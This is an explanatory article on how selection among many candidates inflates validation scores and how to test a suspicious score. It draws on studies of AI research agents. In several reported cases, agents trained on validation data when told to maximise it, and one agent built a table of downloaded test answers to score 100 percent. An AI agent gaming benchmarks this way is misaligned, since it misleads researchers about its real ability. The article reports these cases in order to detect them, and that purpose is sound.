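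Part of the gap would remain even with perfect validation. The candidate with the best test score is partly lucky on the test set, as in the experiments of Fregonara and colleagues, and here that luck counts towards a medal. Medals also have score thresholds, so a tiny difference can decide one when many entries score similarly. The 9 to 13 points are therefore an upper limit on what better selection could gain and should not be read as a measure of overfitting.

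### Fixed splits and hidden labels

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, re-examined the gap with a new agent and 30 of the competitions. In the earlier systems, agents split the data themselves, wrote their own scoring code and reported the resulting scores. Two candidates could therefore have scores from different examples and different procedures. The new system, AIRA2, divides the labelled data once and uses the same division for every candidate:

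- **Training set, 80 percent:** The agents can see these examples and labels.
- **Search set, 10 percent:** A separate program scores each candidate on this set. The agents see the score but not the labels.
- **Selection set, 10 percent:** The system uses this set only once, to choose the final submission.

To measure the effect, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran the system with self-reported scores. They judged both versions by percentile rank. An entry that places R-th among N has a percentile rank of 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1), so first place is 100 and last place is 0. These are the averages over all competitions, with standard errors of about 4 points:

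| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed splits, hidden labels | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Self-reported scores, changing splits | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

With fixed splits and hidden labels, the agents kept improving, even though the system held back a fifth of the labelled data. The researchers put the advantage at 18.4 points after 72 hours, although the averages in the table differ by 19.7. With self-reported scores, performance peaked early and then declined in their plot over time. It is safer to say that progress stopped, since the averages at 24 and 72 hours differ by only 0.5 points and the share of runs that earned a medal rose from 46.5 to 47.5 percent.

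Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier agents suffered from noisy evaluation, not from adapting to the particular validation examples, which they call memorisation. In their experiments, agents received scores on the search set for 72 hours. If the agents had been adapting to its quirks, submissions chosen by that score should have done progressively worse on the test set, but their test performance rose throughout. Choosing by the untouched selection set made little difference. The remaining gap to the candidate with the best test score was about 4 percentile points, some of which must be luck on the test set.

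This is good evidence that adaptive reuse did little harm in these runs. It does not show which kind of noise had stopped the earlier agents, because the new procedure changed several things at once. Drawing a new split for every setting inflates the winning score, but in the experiment Schneider and colleagues examined, it also led to slightly better choices. It is therefore unlikely to explain a loss of nearly 20 percentile points on its own. Faulty or overly generous scoring code could do more damage.

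Hambardzumyan and colleagues found a bug in an agent's code for a competition that asks for the probabilities that users preferred the first of two chatbots, preferred the second, or called a tie. The score is log loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions and about 1.1 for giving each outcome a probability of one third. The agent's code stored the correct outcomes as text, such as "winner_model_a", but set the scoring function to use the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function could not match the text to the numbers, so it returned 0.0 for any predictions.

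A search that relies on such a score will keep an unremarkable model as its best candidate indefinitely, because no other model can beat a perfect result. Scoring the model's predictions with separate code would expose the bug, but a fresh random split would not, since the code returns 0.0 on every split.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues propose a reason why agents can reuse a validation set heavily without overfitting much: successful training strategies usually have short descriptions. A choice of architecture, optimiser and learning rate leaves little room for information about particular validation examples. They tested the idea with three agents, all running Claude Opus:

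1. An explorer improves a model for up to several hundred rounds and sees only its validation scores.
2. A compressor reads the explorer's records and describes the strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
3. A reproducer, starting with no memory of the search, trains a model from this description and the training set. It has no validation data and may not tune anything.

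If the explorer's score depended on quirks of the validation set, the reproducer should do worse.

The eight tasks included predicting income from census data, classifying images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and training a language model. Most validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. The researchers call each model that set a new best validation score a checkpoint, and they tried to reproduce all 41. In 38 cases, the reproducer's validation result was better than the explorer's or within 5 percent of it. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

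The descriptions carried the necessary information. Reproducers given a blank description did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt on the six tasks where the researchers tried this. For the language model, even a 16-token description was enough. With 8 tokens, the compressor had to leave out the batch size and other settings, and performance dropped sharply.

However, the 5 percent tolerance is generous. If the explorer's accuracy is 94 percent, a reproducer can score 4.7 points lower and still pass. The average inflation in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments was between 0.1 and 1.8 points, so this test would miss it. A more sensitive check is to compare the explorers' validation scores with their scores on held-out examples that no agent used, and the two stayed close.

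A short description also gives a weak guarantee. If a language model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are up to about 10^165 descriptions of 32 tokens or fewer. The union bound then gives a margin of 20 points for 5,000 validation examples and 6 points for 50,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it counts every string of tokens, including nonsense. The bound also applies to the reproducer's model but not the explorer's.

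### One bit of feedback per experiment

In a second experiment, the explorer received only one bit of validation feedback after each attempt, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. The original Ladder of Blum and Hardt reveals more, because it publishes a rounded score after each clear improvement.

The explorer could make up to 50 attempts, and the search ended early if it reached seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so histories with seven improvements differ only in where the other six fall among the remaining 49 attempts. There are about 14 million such histories, and the 4.7-point margin given earlier for 5,000 examples is based on that number.

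Scores vary less when accuracy is far from 50 percent, and a sharper inequality uses this to reduce the margin to 2.5 points for the final CIFAR-10 model, which had a validation accuracy of 93.9 percent. Across the five classification tasks, the margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points. Where the intervals for an early and a late model don't overlap, the improvement is real and not an effect of selection.

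On all eight tasks, explorers restricted to one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as those that saw exact scores, or slightly better. Each task had only three runs of each kind, so small differences mean little. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the useful information in a validation score is coarse, because agents often choose between strategies so different that a yes or no is sufficient.

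With one-bit feedback, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points on the five classification tasks, all within the guaranteed margins. But for a finished model on sets of these sizes, 1.9 points is at least four standard errors. Chance differences between the two sets are therefore an unlikely explanation, and the selected model may have been slightly overfitted to the validation set.

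### Agents that trained on the validation set

Bertran and colleagues then tried to produce overfitting. They gave explorers the validation examples with their labels and told them that their only objective was to maximise validation accuracy. They also made several of the validation sets much smaller and added label errors to two tasks. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and put errors in 10 percent of the training and validation labels.

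The agents soon began training on the validation set, which was the easiest way to raise the score. Some added the validation examples to the training set, and others fine-tuned a finished network on them. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result.

Reproducers had no access to the validation examples, so they could not overfit to them. The researchers raised the limit on descriptions to 128 tokens and flagged a checkpoint if the reproducer's result fell more than 5 percent short of the explorer's validation result. This test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

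Those figures come from an unusually favourable test, because more than a third of the checkpoints had overfitted. In that test, 38 of the 44 flags were correct. If only 5 percent of checkpoints had overfitted and the error rates were the same, just over a third of the flags would be correct. A reproducer can also fail because a sound strategy is too complicated to describe briefly.

The overfitting came from leakage, not lucky selection. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the 200 validation images could even exceed the noise ceiling of about 90 percent by memorising their wrong labels. The experiment shows that failure to reproduce can expose leakage that produces a large gap, but not that the method would detect a winner whose score is 1 or 2 points too high because it was the luckiest of several hundred candidates.

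### Longer searches and smaller validation sets

The one-bit guarantee covers 50 attempts, far fewer than autoresearch made in two days. If an agent made 700 attempts and found 20 improvements, the same calculation would give a margin of 9.6 points instead of 4.7 for 5,000 examples. The actual inflation could still be small, but the theory would no longer rule out a large one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power. Benchmarks with private test scores can detect this. In AutoResearchExam, built by Bespoke Labs, agents try to raise validation scores on 29 tasks for 24 hours while a hidden test set measures their progress.

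There is less evidence about small validation sets. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets as small as 200 examples only when agents could also train on them, so their results cannot separate the effect of size from that of leakage. A more informative experiment would use an equally small set but show the agents only their scores.

A smaller validation set can help when the number of evaluations is limited. *RoboPhD* (2026) reports experiments limited to a total of 1,500 evaluations, each on a single example. GEPA, a method that improves language-model prompts by imitating evolution, could try about 7 candidates with 200 validation examples or about 13 with 100. The smaller set led to better test scores in all eight comparisons involving GEPA and autoresearch. Halving the set increases the standard error by about 40 percent, but the benefit of trying more candidates outweighed the added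 noise in these experiments.

That trade-off may not hold for hundreds of candidates. If 100 candidates each have a true accuracy of 90 percent and make independent errors, the best score on 100 validation examples would be about 7.5 points too high. An agent that built on its top scorers would often be building on candidates that scored well by chance.

### When the agent has already seen the benchmark

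All these experiments rest on the assumption that the agent learns about the validation examples only through its scores. A language model may also have seen them, or discussions of them, during pretraining on web text. Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains their results: the explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, and reproducers did worse when the descriptions were too short. They accept that these reasons are not conclusive and recommend using data collected after the model's training ended.

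Both observations are evidence against an agent that remembers the answers or the best strategy outright, but weaker evidence against one that uses general advice that depends on the benchmark. For CIFAR-10, the researchers took both the validation images and the held-out images from the standard test set, which developers have used for years to decide which training methods work. An agent that has read about those methods could score higher on both sets, and the gap between them would stay small. The audit by Recht and colleagues suggests this effect is minor for CIFAR-10. One of the eight tasks avoids the problem almost entirely because it uses artificial gene-expression data, and reproducers succeeded at all four of its checkpoints.

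Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that many winning Kaggle solutions are public, and that a longer search may simply give an agent more chances to recall one. A recalled solution can still work well on new data, so its score is not necessarily inflated, but the score is weaker evidence of the agent's ability to do research.

Recalling or looking up the answers is different from overfitting to noise. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems with five of those 11 results. On a task with questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the dataset's public files and built a table that matched test questions to their answers. It scored 100 percent, while the best published system scored 78 percent. On another task, it trained on public data that the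 benchmark used as its test set. Hiding the labels from the agent's workspace could not prevent this, because the answers were available online.

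## How to test a suspicious score

Reading the agent's code was enough to expose the recalled answers in AIRA2. Other causes of a high score are harder to find, and the checks for them range in effort from looking at a training log to collecting new data. A team should start with the easiest checks, because they can rule out some explanations before it retrains a model.

### Training and validation curves

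Most training software records accuracy and loss on the training and validation sets after every epoch, so these curves take no extra work to obtain. They can reveal a checkpoint that scored well by chance. If a network scored 93 percent at the chosen epoch but 91 percent at the epochs just before and after it, the extra 2 points are probably due to chance. The curves also show the late fall in validation accuracy that occurs when a network fits wrong labels.

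Curves reveal little about the other explanations. If the validation set contains many copies of training examples, training and validation accuracy rise together and the curves look normal. Systematic label errors have the same effect. A curve also describes only one candidate, so it can't show how many others the team tried.

Validation loss can rise while validation accuracy is still improving, and developers often take the rising loss as a sign of overfitting. The usual loss for one example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. Suppose that at an early epoch a network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.8 on 920 of 1,000 validation photographs and 0.2 on the other 80. Its accuracy is 92 percent and its average loss is 0.33. Later it gives the recorded label a probability of 0.99 on 930 photographs and 0.0001 on the other 70. Accuracy has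 risen to 93 percent, but the average loss has almost doubled to 0.65 because the network now gives the recorded label almost no probability on the photographs it gets wrong.

In *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021) trained small networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Loss fell for most validation examples but rose to extreme values for a small minority, which stayed largely the same throughout training. In their tests on digits, the smallest networks lost accuracy as their loss rose, while larger ones tended to gain it. Rising loss is therefore weak evidence against a high accuracy, although it matters to anyone who relies on the network's probabilities. A wrong validation label also produces extreme loss when the network gives the correct answer a high probability, so the examples with the highest loss are a good place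 to look for label errors.

### When validation accuracy is higher than training accuracy

A network usually does better on the examples it trained on, so a higher validation accuracy looks suspicious. There are several harmless reasons for it:

- **Dropout.** It switches off parts of the network during training but not during validation.
- **Augmentation.** The network trains on cropped, rotated or distorted pictures, which are harder than the intact pictures in the validation set.
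- **Timing.** Software often averages training accuracy over an epoch, while the network is still improving, and measures validation accuracy at the end.
- **An easier split.** With 1,000 photographs and a true accuracy of 90 percent, chance alone makes the score at least a point too high about one time in seven.

To check the first three causes, the team can score the finished network on the training set the same way it scores the validation set, with dropout and augmentation off. Training accuracy will usually be higher than validation accuracy. If it isn't, the team can check whether the other candidates also score higher on the validation set. Copies of training examples in the validation set are an unlikely cause, because a network seldom does better on a copy than on the original.

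### A confidence interval for the best of 100

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the team picked the network before seeing its score. A simple correction, due to Šidák, makes the interval wide enough to cover every candidate. If each of 100 intervals fails with probability a, and the failures are independent, all of them hold with probability (1 − a)^100. Setting this to 0.95 gives

a = 1 − 0.95^(1/100) = 0.00051

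The team then finds the true accuracy at which a single network would have a 0.00051 probability of scoring this high. For the network that scored 93 percent on 1,000 photographs, this lower bound is 90.0 percent by the exact binomial calculation. Without the correction, it would be 91.5 percent. The corrected bound is about the same as the other networks' average, so luck remains a possible explanation.

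The correction is stricter than necessary when candidates make the same mistakes. In *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, Rink and Brannath (2022) account for this by resampling the held-out examples many times and scoring all the candidates on each sample. If the scores rise and fall together, luck adds little to the best score and the correction is small. In a breast cancer example, they used separate data to narrow 100 models down to six, all of which scored 96.0 percent on 175 held-out cases. The exact lower bound was 91.0 percent with Šidák's correction and 92.6 percent for a single model chosen in advance. Their method gave 92.8 percent.

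The simulations used simple linear models and at most 150 held-out examples, so they provide little evidence about large networks. Any such interval accounts only for luck among a fixed list of candidates, not for copies or systematic errors. If earlier scores guided the search, the number of candidates tried is also smaller than the number that could have been tried.

### Checking the labels and looking for copies

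The next comparison is with the noise ceiling, which is 1 minus the rate of unpredictable label errors. A score well above the ceiling needs an explanation other than true accuracy or ordinary luck. But a score can be inflated and still fall below the ceiling. For example, if the ceiling is 90 percent, a network with a true accuracy of 82 percent can score 85 percent.

The comparison is only as reliable as the estimated error rate. If a team checks 200 labels and finds 20 wrong, the 95 percent interval for the error rate is 6.6 to 14.9 percent, which puts the ceiling between 85 and 93 percent. If several people have labelled each example in the same way as the held-out split, the method of Ishida and colleagues can estimate the ceiling from the labels alone, without the inputs or a model.

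A search for copies, like the one Barz and Denzler ran on CIFAR, takes a little computing time and some checking by eye. The team can then drop the copied examples from the validation set and rescore the network without retraining. The search finds pictures that look alike, but it can miss two scans of one patient or two segments of one recording, so the team also needs to know where the data came from.

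The most informative check on the labels is how often the network reproduces the ones known to be wrong. Suppose it misclassifies 5 percent of photographs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. With two possible labels, it will match about 5 percent of the wrong ones. With ten, it will match only about 0.6 percent, because it must also make the same mistake as the annotator. A match rate of 40 percent would mean that the network had learned or memorised the errors. A rate slightly higher than expected is weaker evidence, because both annotators and networks make more mistakes on ambiguous photographs.

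Where the network reproduces wrong labels helps to identify the cause. If it does so mainly on photographs with a near-twin in the training set, it has probably memorised the labels. If it does so mainly on one kind of photograph, such as huskies in the snow, the label errors are probably systematic. This check needs careful relabelling by people who can't see the network's answers, and it can't detect a model that scored highest by luck.

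### Retraining with new seeds and splits

Retraining is the first check that directly tests for luck. The team keeps the winning settings, trains perhaps five networks with new seeds, and scores them on the same validation set. If the new networks average 90 percent, most of the original lead came from the seed or checkpoint. If they average 93 percent, the settings are better on these photographs, but they may not be better on a different split.

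To test whether the winner's lead depended on one lucky split, the team can pool the training and validation data, split them again at random, and retrain the winner and a few rivals. If it did, the lead should shrink. The new scores are not completely independent, because the original validation photographs helped to choose the settings. A stricter version is to have someone with no access to the search retrain the model from a short description, as Bertran and colleagues did with agents.

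New random splits don't remove leakage. If the data contain many copies, every random split puts some of them in both the training and validation sets. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates this with an invented study of 600 short brain recordings from 30 people. Cross-validation gives 97.0 percent accuracy when recordings from the same person appear in both sets, and 71.0 percent when one person is held out at a time. Repeating the random splits would produce similar scores each time, which could make the inflated score look reliable. To prevent this, the team has to keep everything from one person, or one burst of photographs, in the same set.

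### Shuffled labels

If a team shuffles all the labels and repeats its whole procedure, its score should be close to chance. A much higher score means information is leaking or the scoring code is wrong. Baygin and colleagues give an invented example with 60 cases, 10,000 meaningless input features and random labels. Using all the labels to choose features before cross-validation gives 93.3 percent accuracy, but choosing them again within each training set gives 51.7 percent.

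With B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 999 shuffled runs reach the real score, the p-value is 0.005. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffles, each with a full round of training, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. One shuffled run is often enough to expose a serious leak. With two equally common labels and 1,000 photographs, it should score 50 percent, with a standard error of 1.6 points. A score of 70 percent would be far too high to attribute to chance, even if it were the best of 100 shuffled runs.

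Shuffling the labels reveals a leak from duplicate photographs only if the team gives both copies the same label. If the copies get different labels, memorising one doesn't help the network predict the other's label, and the leak goes unnoticed. If they get the same label, a network that memorises the labels will score 70 percent when copies make up 40 percent of the validation set. Shuffling also destroys systematic label errors, so this test can't detect them.

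A version that needs much less compute tests only the scoring code. The team scores the finished network's predictions against shuffled validation labels. The faulty function that returned a perfect log loss for any predictions would have failed this test immediately.

### A fresh test set

The most convincing way to test whether a high score was luck is to score the winning model on data that no one has used before. The new score is free of selection bias, and copies of training examples can't inflate it, provided the new data contains none. The team should also score several rival models on the new data to check whether its examples are simply harder.

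The fresh set must be large enough to show a fall in the winner's score. In another invented example from Baygin and colleagues, a team makes 50 choices using the same 200 test cases and reaches 92.0 percent, then gets 86.0 percent on 200 untouched cases. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so even this 6-point gap would be borderline evidence of a fall. With 2,000 cases in each set, the same gap would be clear evidence.

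Some of the fresh labels need to come from more careful annotators, because the original ones would repeat their systematic errors.

### Working through a score of 94 percent

Suppose a team chooses the most accurate of 100 networks on 1,000 photographs, each labeled as one of two classes. The winner scores 94 percent, but the team believes that 10 percent of the labels are wrong at random. If so, the highest expected accuracy is 90 percent, with a standard error of 0.95 points, and the winner's score is 4.2 standard errors above it.

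Luck is an unlikely explanation for the score. On the bell-curve approximation, a single network at the ceiling would score this high about once in 80,000 tries, so at least one of 100 would do so about once in 800. The exact binomial calculation puts the chance for 100 networks at about once in 2,300. Even that overstates the chance, because networks at the ceiling are always right, so they give identical answers and get identical scores. Having 100 of them therefore adds no extra chances. Networks that make mistakes have a lower expected score. The corrected lower bound for the winner's accuracy is 91.1 percent, which is also above the ceiling.

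The team should therefore check four other explanations first:

- **A wrong noise estimate.** If the 10 percent came from checking 200 labels, the true rate could be as low as 6.6 percent. The ceiling would then be 93.4 percent, and 94 would be unremarkable for a near-perfect network.
- **A bug.** If the code drops photographs that the network fails to process, losing 43 failures is enough to turn 90 percent into 94. Counting the scored photographs would reveal this.
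- **Copies.** Even if the network is always right on other photographs, copies must make up about 40 percent of the validation set to produce this score. Among 50 photographs picked at random, about 20 would have a copy in the training set, so a short search should find them.
- **Systematic errors.** The network matches 940 labels. If exactly 100 are wrong, at most 900 of its matches can be correct labels, so it must have reproduced at least 40 wrong ones.

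The last calculation also applies if the cause is copies, and it means the team can relabel a random sample instead of every photograph. In a sample of 200, about 20 photographs should have wrong labels, and the network should reproduce eight or more of those labels. A network with unrelated mistakes on 5 percent of photographs would reproduce about one.

If the noise estimate and the code are both sound, the remaining checks should give different results for different causes:

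| Check | Copies | Systematic errors | Lucky selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels reproduced | Many, mostly on copies | Many, on one kind of photograph | Few |
| Rescoring without copies | Score falls | Little change | Little change |
| New seeds or a new random split | Score stays high | Score stays high | Score usually falls |
| Fresh photographs, same annotators | Score falls | Score stays high | Score falls |

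Luck becomes a plausible explanation if the winner scores the same 94 percent on only 200 photographs, with 5 percent random label errors, and the other 99 networks average 90. The score is now below the ceiling of 95 percent. All the networks are scored against the same wrong labels, so their scores differ only because of their own mistakes. A network that scores 90 percent here has a clean accuracy of 94.4 percent, and the chance variation from its mistakes is √(0.944 × 0.056 / 200), or about 1.6 points. The best of 100 equally good networks should score about 2.5 times this amount above the average, at 94 percent.

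In this version, the corrected lower bound is 86.5 percent, so the interval easily includes 90. Retraining the winning settings with new seeds is a sensible next step, and the new networks will probably score close to 90. Luck is a less likely explanation if the networks tend to fail on the same photographs, because with a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, the expected best score is only 92.9 percent. Even if luck could produce the score, there may still be copies, so the team should do a quick search for them.

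### Nested cross-validation

These checks examine a score after the selection. Nested cross-validation prevents selection from inflating the reported score in the first place, by repeating the entire search without the examples used for the final evaluation. With ten outer parts and five inner parts, it works as follows:

1. Divide the data into ten parts and set one aside.
2. Divide the rest into five smaller parts. Train every candidate five times, leaving out a different part each time, and average its scores on the parts left out.
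3. Choose the candidate with the best average and train it again on all the data except the part set aside in step 1.
4. Score it once on that part.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for each of the other nine parts and combine the results.

Any preprocessing that learns from data, such as scaling or choosing features, has to start afresh in each round of training. The total number of training runs is

outer parts × (inner parts × candidates + 1)

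With 20 candidates, this is 10 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 1,010 training runs. Five hyperparameters with four values each make 1,024 combinations, which take 51,210 runs. Baygin and colleagues suggest trying a random sample of the combinations, which takes 5,010 runs for a sample of 100. If each run takes an hour, that is still about 209 days on one machine, so nested cross-validation is usually practical only for small models.

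Nested cross-validation estimates how well the whole procedure, including the search, performs on average when it has nine-tenths of the data. It does not score a particular network, since the ten rounds may choose ten different settings. The team normally runs the search once more on all the data to get the model it will use, and reports the nested estimate for that model because it has no separate score. A team that wants to check the 93 percent score of a network it already has needs new data.

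Nested cross-validation removes the bias that comes from choosing the candidate with the best score. It doesn't correct wrong labels, and copies of an example still inflate the result if they fall on both sides of an outer split. *bioLeak* (2026), an R package, can keep each person's data together in the outer splits. It can also choose the simplest candidate whose inner score is within one standard error of the best, so that a tiny lead doesn't decide the choice. Nesting adds little if the team fixed every setting in advance or has a large test set that it will use only once.

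### Repeated splits or a sealed test set

Repeated splitting takes less computation than nesting and shows how much a score depends on the split. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with 120 invented cases, 20 of them positive. In 20 random splits with 18 test cases each, accuracy ranges from 77.8 to 94.4 percent, and the test set with the highest accuracy contains only one positive case. The standard deviation is 5.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for 20 repetitions of five-fold cross-validation with the same share of positives in each fold.

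The smaller figure is not a measure of how accurately the study estimates performance on new cases. Each repetition tests all 120 cases, so the results vary less, and they can't show what would happen with 120 different people. The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose one model beats another by an average of 2.5 points over 50 splits, and the difference has a standard deviation of 4 points. Treating the splits as independent gives a t-statistic of 4.4, which looks decisive. A common correction accounts for the overlap between training sets:

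t = average difference / √( (1/R + test size / training size) × variance of the differences )

R is the number of splits. With nine times as many training examples as test examples, t falls to 1.7 and the p-value rises to 0.09. Roth's experiments showed that intervals calculated from the scores of separate folds are too narrow for a similar reason.

A sealed test set avoids these complications because it gives one score for one finished network, as long as the team makes no further changes in response to that score. But the team can't train on the sealed examples. If it seals a fifth of its data, the standard error of the test score at 90 percent accuracy is about 6 percentage points with 120 examples in total, 2 points with 1,000 and 0.7 points with 10,000. Baygin and colleagues therefore recommend repeated cross-validation below about 100 independent units, such as patients, and a sealed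 test set above about 10,000. Between those sizes, they favour nested cross-validation if the team does a substantial search.

### Mutation validation

Mutation validation takes a different approach and uses no held-out data. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2023), in *Model Validation Using Mutated Training Labels*, deliberately change some of the training labels, retrain the model, and see whether it accepts the false labels. They calculate

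m = (1 − 2η)a + b − c + η

where η is the share of labels changed, and all three accuracies are on the training examples:

- a is the retrained model's accuracy on the original labels
- b is the original model's accuracy on the original labels
- c is the retrained model's accuracy on the changed labels

With η = 0.2, a model that learns the true pattern perfectly and ignores every false label has a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.8, so m = 1. A model that memorises everything has a = 0.8, b = 1 and c = 1, so m = 0.68.

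On six artificial datasets with 100 training points each, the researchers checked whether the two kinds of model that scored highest under each method suited the shape of the data. Mutation validation was right for 92 percent of its recommendations, cross-validation for 53 percent and test accuracy for 55 percent. These percentages exaggerate mutation validation's advantage. Mutation validation and test accuracy each recommended 11 right models, but mutation validation recommended 12 in all, while test accuracy recommended 20 because of ties. The researchers had also decided which models were right partly by looking at the data.

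Mutation validation gave more consistent results when decision trees were tuned repeatedly on five small datasets, but consistent results can still be inaccurate. When it was used to tune dropout for a network on CIFAR-10, it selected a rate of 0.4 in all ten runs, while validation and test accuracy were both highest at 0.2 every time.

Copies in the validation set and lucky splits can't affect m, so it is a useful second check. But m measures whether a model resists false labels, and large networks often memorise them without losing much accuracy on new data. Any two networks that fit every training label both before and after the change get an m of 0.68, even if one is far better. Zhang, Harman and colleagues present the method as a complement to held-out validation, not a replacement.

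### A gate for model updates

Teams that already have a working model face a narrower question: is a candidate's higher validation score a good enough reason to replace it? Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposed a fixed rule for this in October 2026. The main version considers 173 possible updates, which change the model's decision threshold or combine it with other models, and uses 1,800 labelled examples that played no part in training:

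1. Divide the examples into three parts. For each part, choose the best update on the other two and compare it with the current model on the part left out.
2. Combine the three sets of results and resample them 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies.
3. Accept an update only if the gain exceeds 0.5 points in at least 95 percent of the samples. The update to use is then the one that scores best on all 1,800 examples.

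The gain is measured in weighted F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and weights the classes by size. Sunaryono compared this rule with accepting any gain, and with an ordinary holdout, which uses two thirds of the examples to choose an update and the rest to test it. An accepted update counted as a false improvement if it did no better than the current model on separate reference data. The measure for the clinical tasks was net benefit, which weighs correct detections against false alarms.

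| Data | False improvements, any gain | False improvements, BRIDGE | False improvements, holdout | Updates accepted per 100, BRIDGE | Updates accepted per 100, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 25.8 | 13.9 |
| Artificial tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 33.9 | 18.6 |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0 | 41.1 |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 30.1 | 19.5 |

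The ordinary holdout was about as reliable, but it accepted fewer updates because it had less data for each step. Most of the reduction in false improvements came from requiring a clear gain. On the 11 new datasets, choosing and judging on the same examples gave only 2.7 percent false improvements when the rule required the same margin and certainty.

Sunaryono's cautious rule also misses many real improvements. Per 100 decisions on those datasets, it led to only 24.9 updates that really improved the model by more than 0.5 points, while accepting any gain led to 59.5. The experiments covered tabular data, and the default updates adjusted or combined existing models, so the error rates may not apply to a search over large image networks. The results still give reason to distrust small validation gains. When the gain was 0.5 points or less, between 38 and 64 percent of the accepted updates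 were false improvements, compared with at most 4 percent when it was above 2 points.

### What to report

Many of these checks would be unnecessary if developers reported how they chose the model. Readers need the number of candidates, including seeds and checkpoints, to estimate how much luck could have raised the score. They also need the selection rule, because choosing the model with the top validation score is different from choosing the simplest model that scores close to it. Developers should also say if earlier scores guided the search.

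Readers can calculate standard errors from the sizes of the training, validation and test sets if the report counts independent units as well as examples. Ten thousand scans from 40 patients are much weaker evidence about new patients than 10,000 scans from 10,000 people. For nested cross-validation, Baygin and colleagues also ask for the number of outer and inner folds, the range of settings searched, the rule for breaking ties, and all preprocessing done within each fold.

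The spread of scores across random seeds shows whether other people are likely to get a similar result with the same settings. The most important figure is the score on data not used for training or model selection. It should be reported with an uncertainty interval, separately from the validation score used to choose the model.

In such a report, the team with 100 networks could say that it saved 20 checkpoints of each network and chose the one of these 2,000 candidates with the highest accuracy on 1,000 validation photographs, 93.0 percent. Five networks trained with the same settings but new seeds scored between 89.9 and 91.4 percent on those photographs. On 1,000 photographs not used for training or selection, the chosen network scored 90.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 89.1 to 92.7. The team would then quote 90.9 percent as the network's accuracy instead of 93.0 percent.
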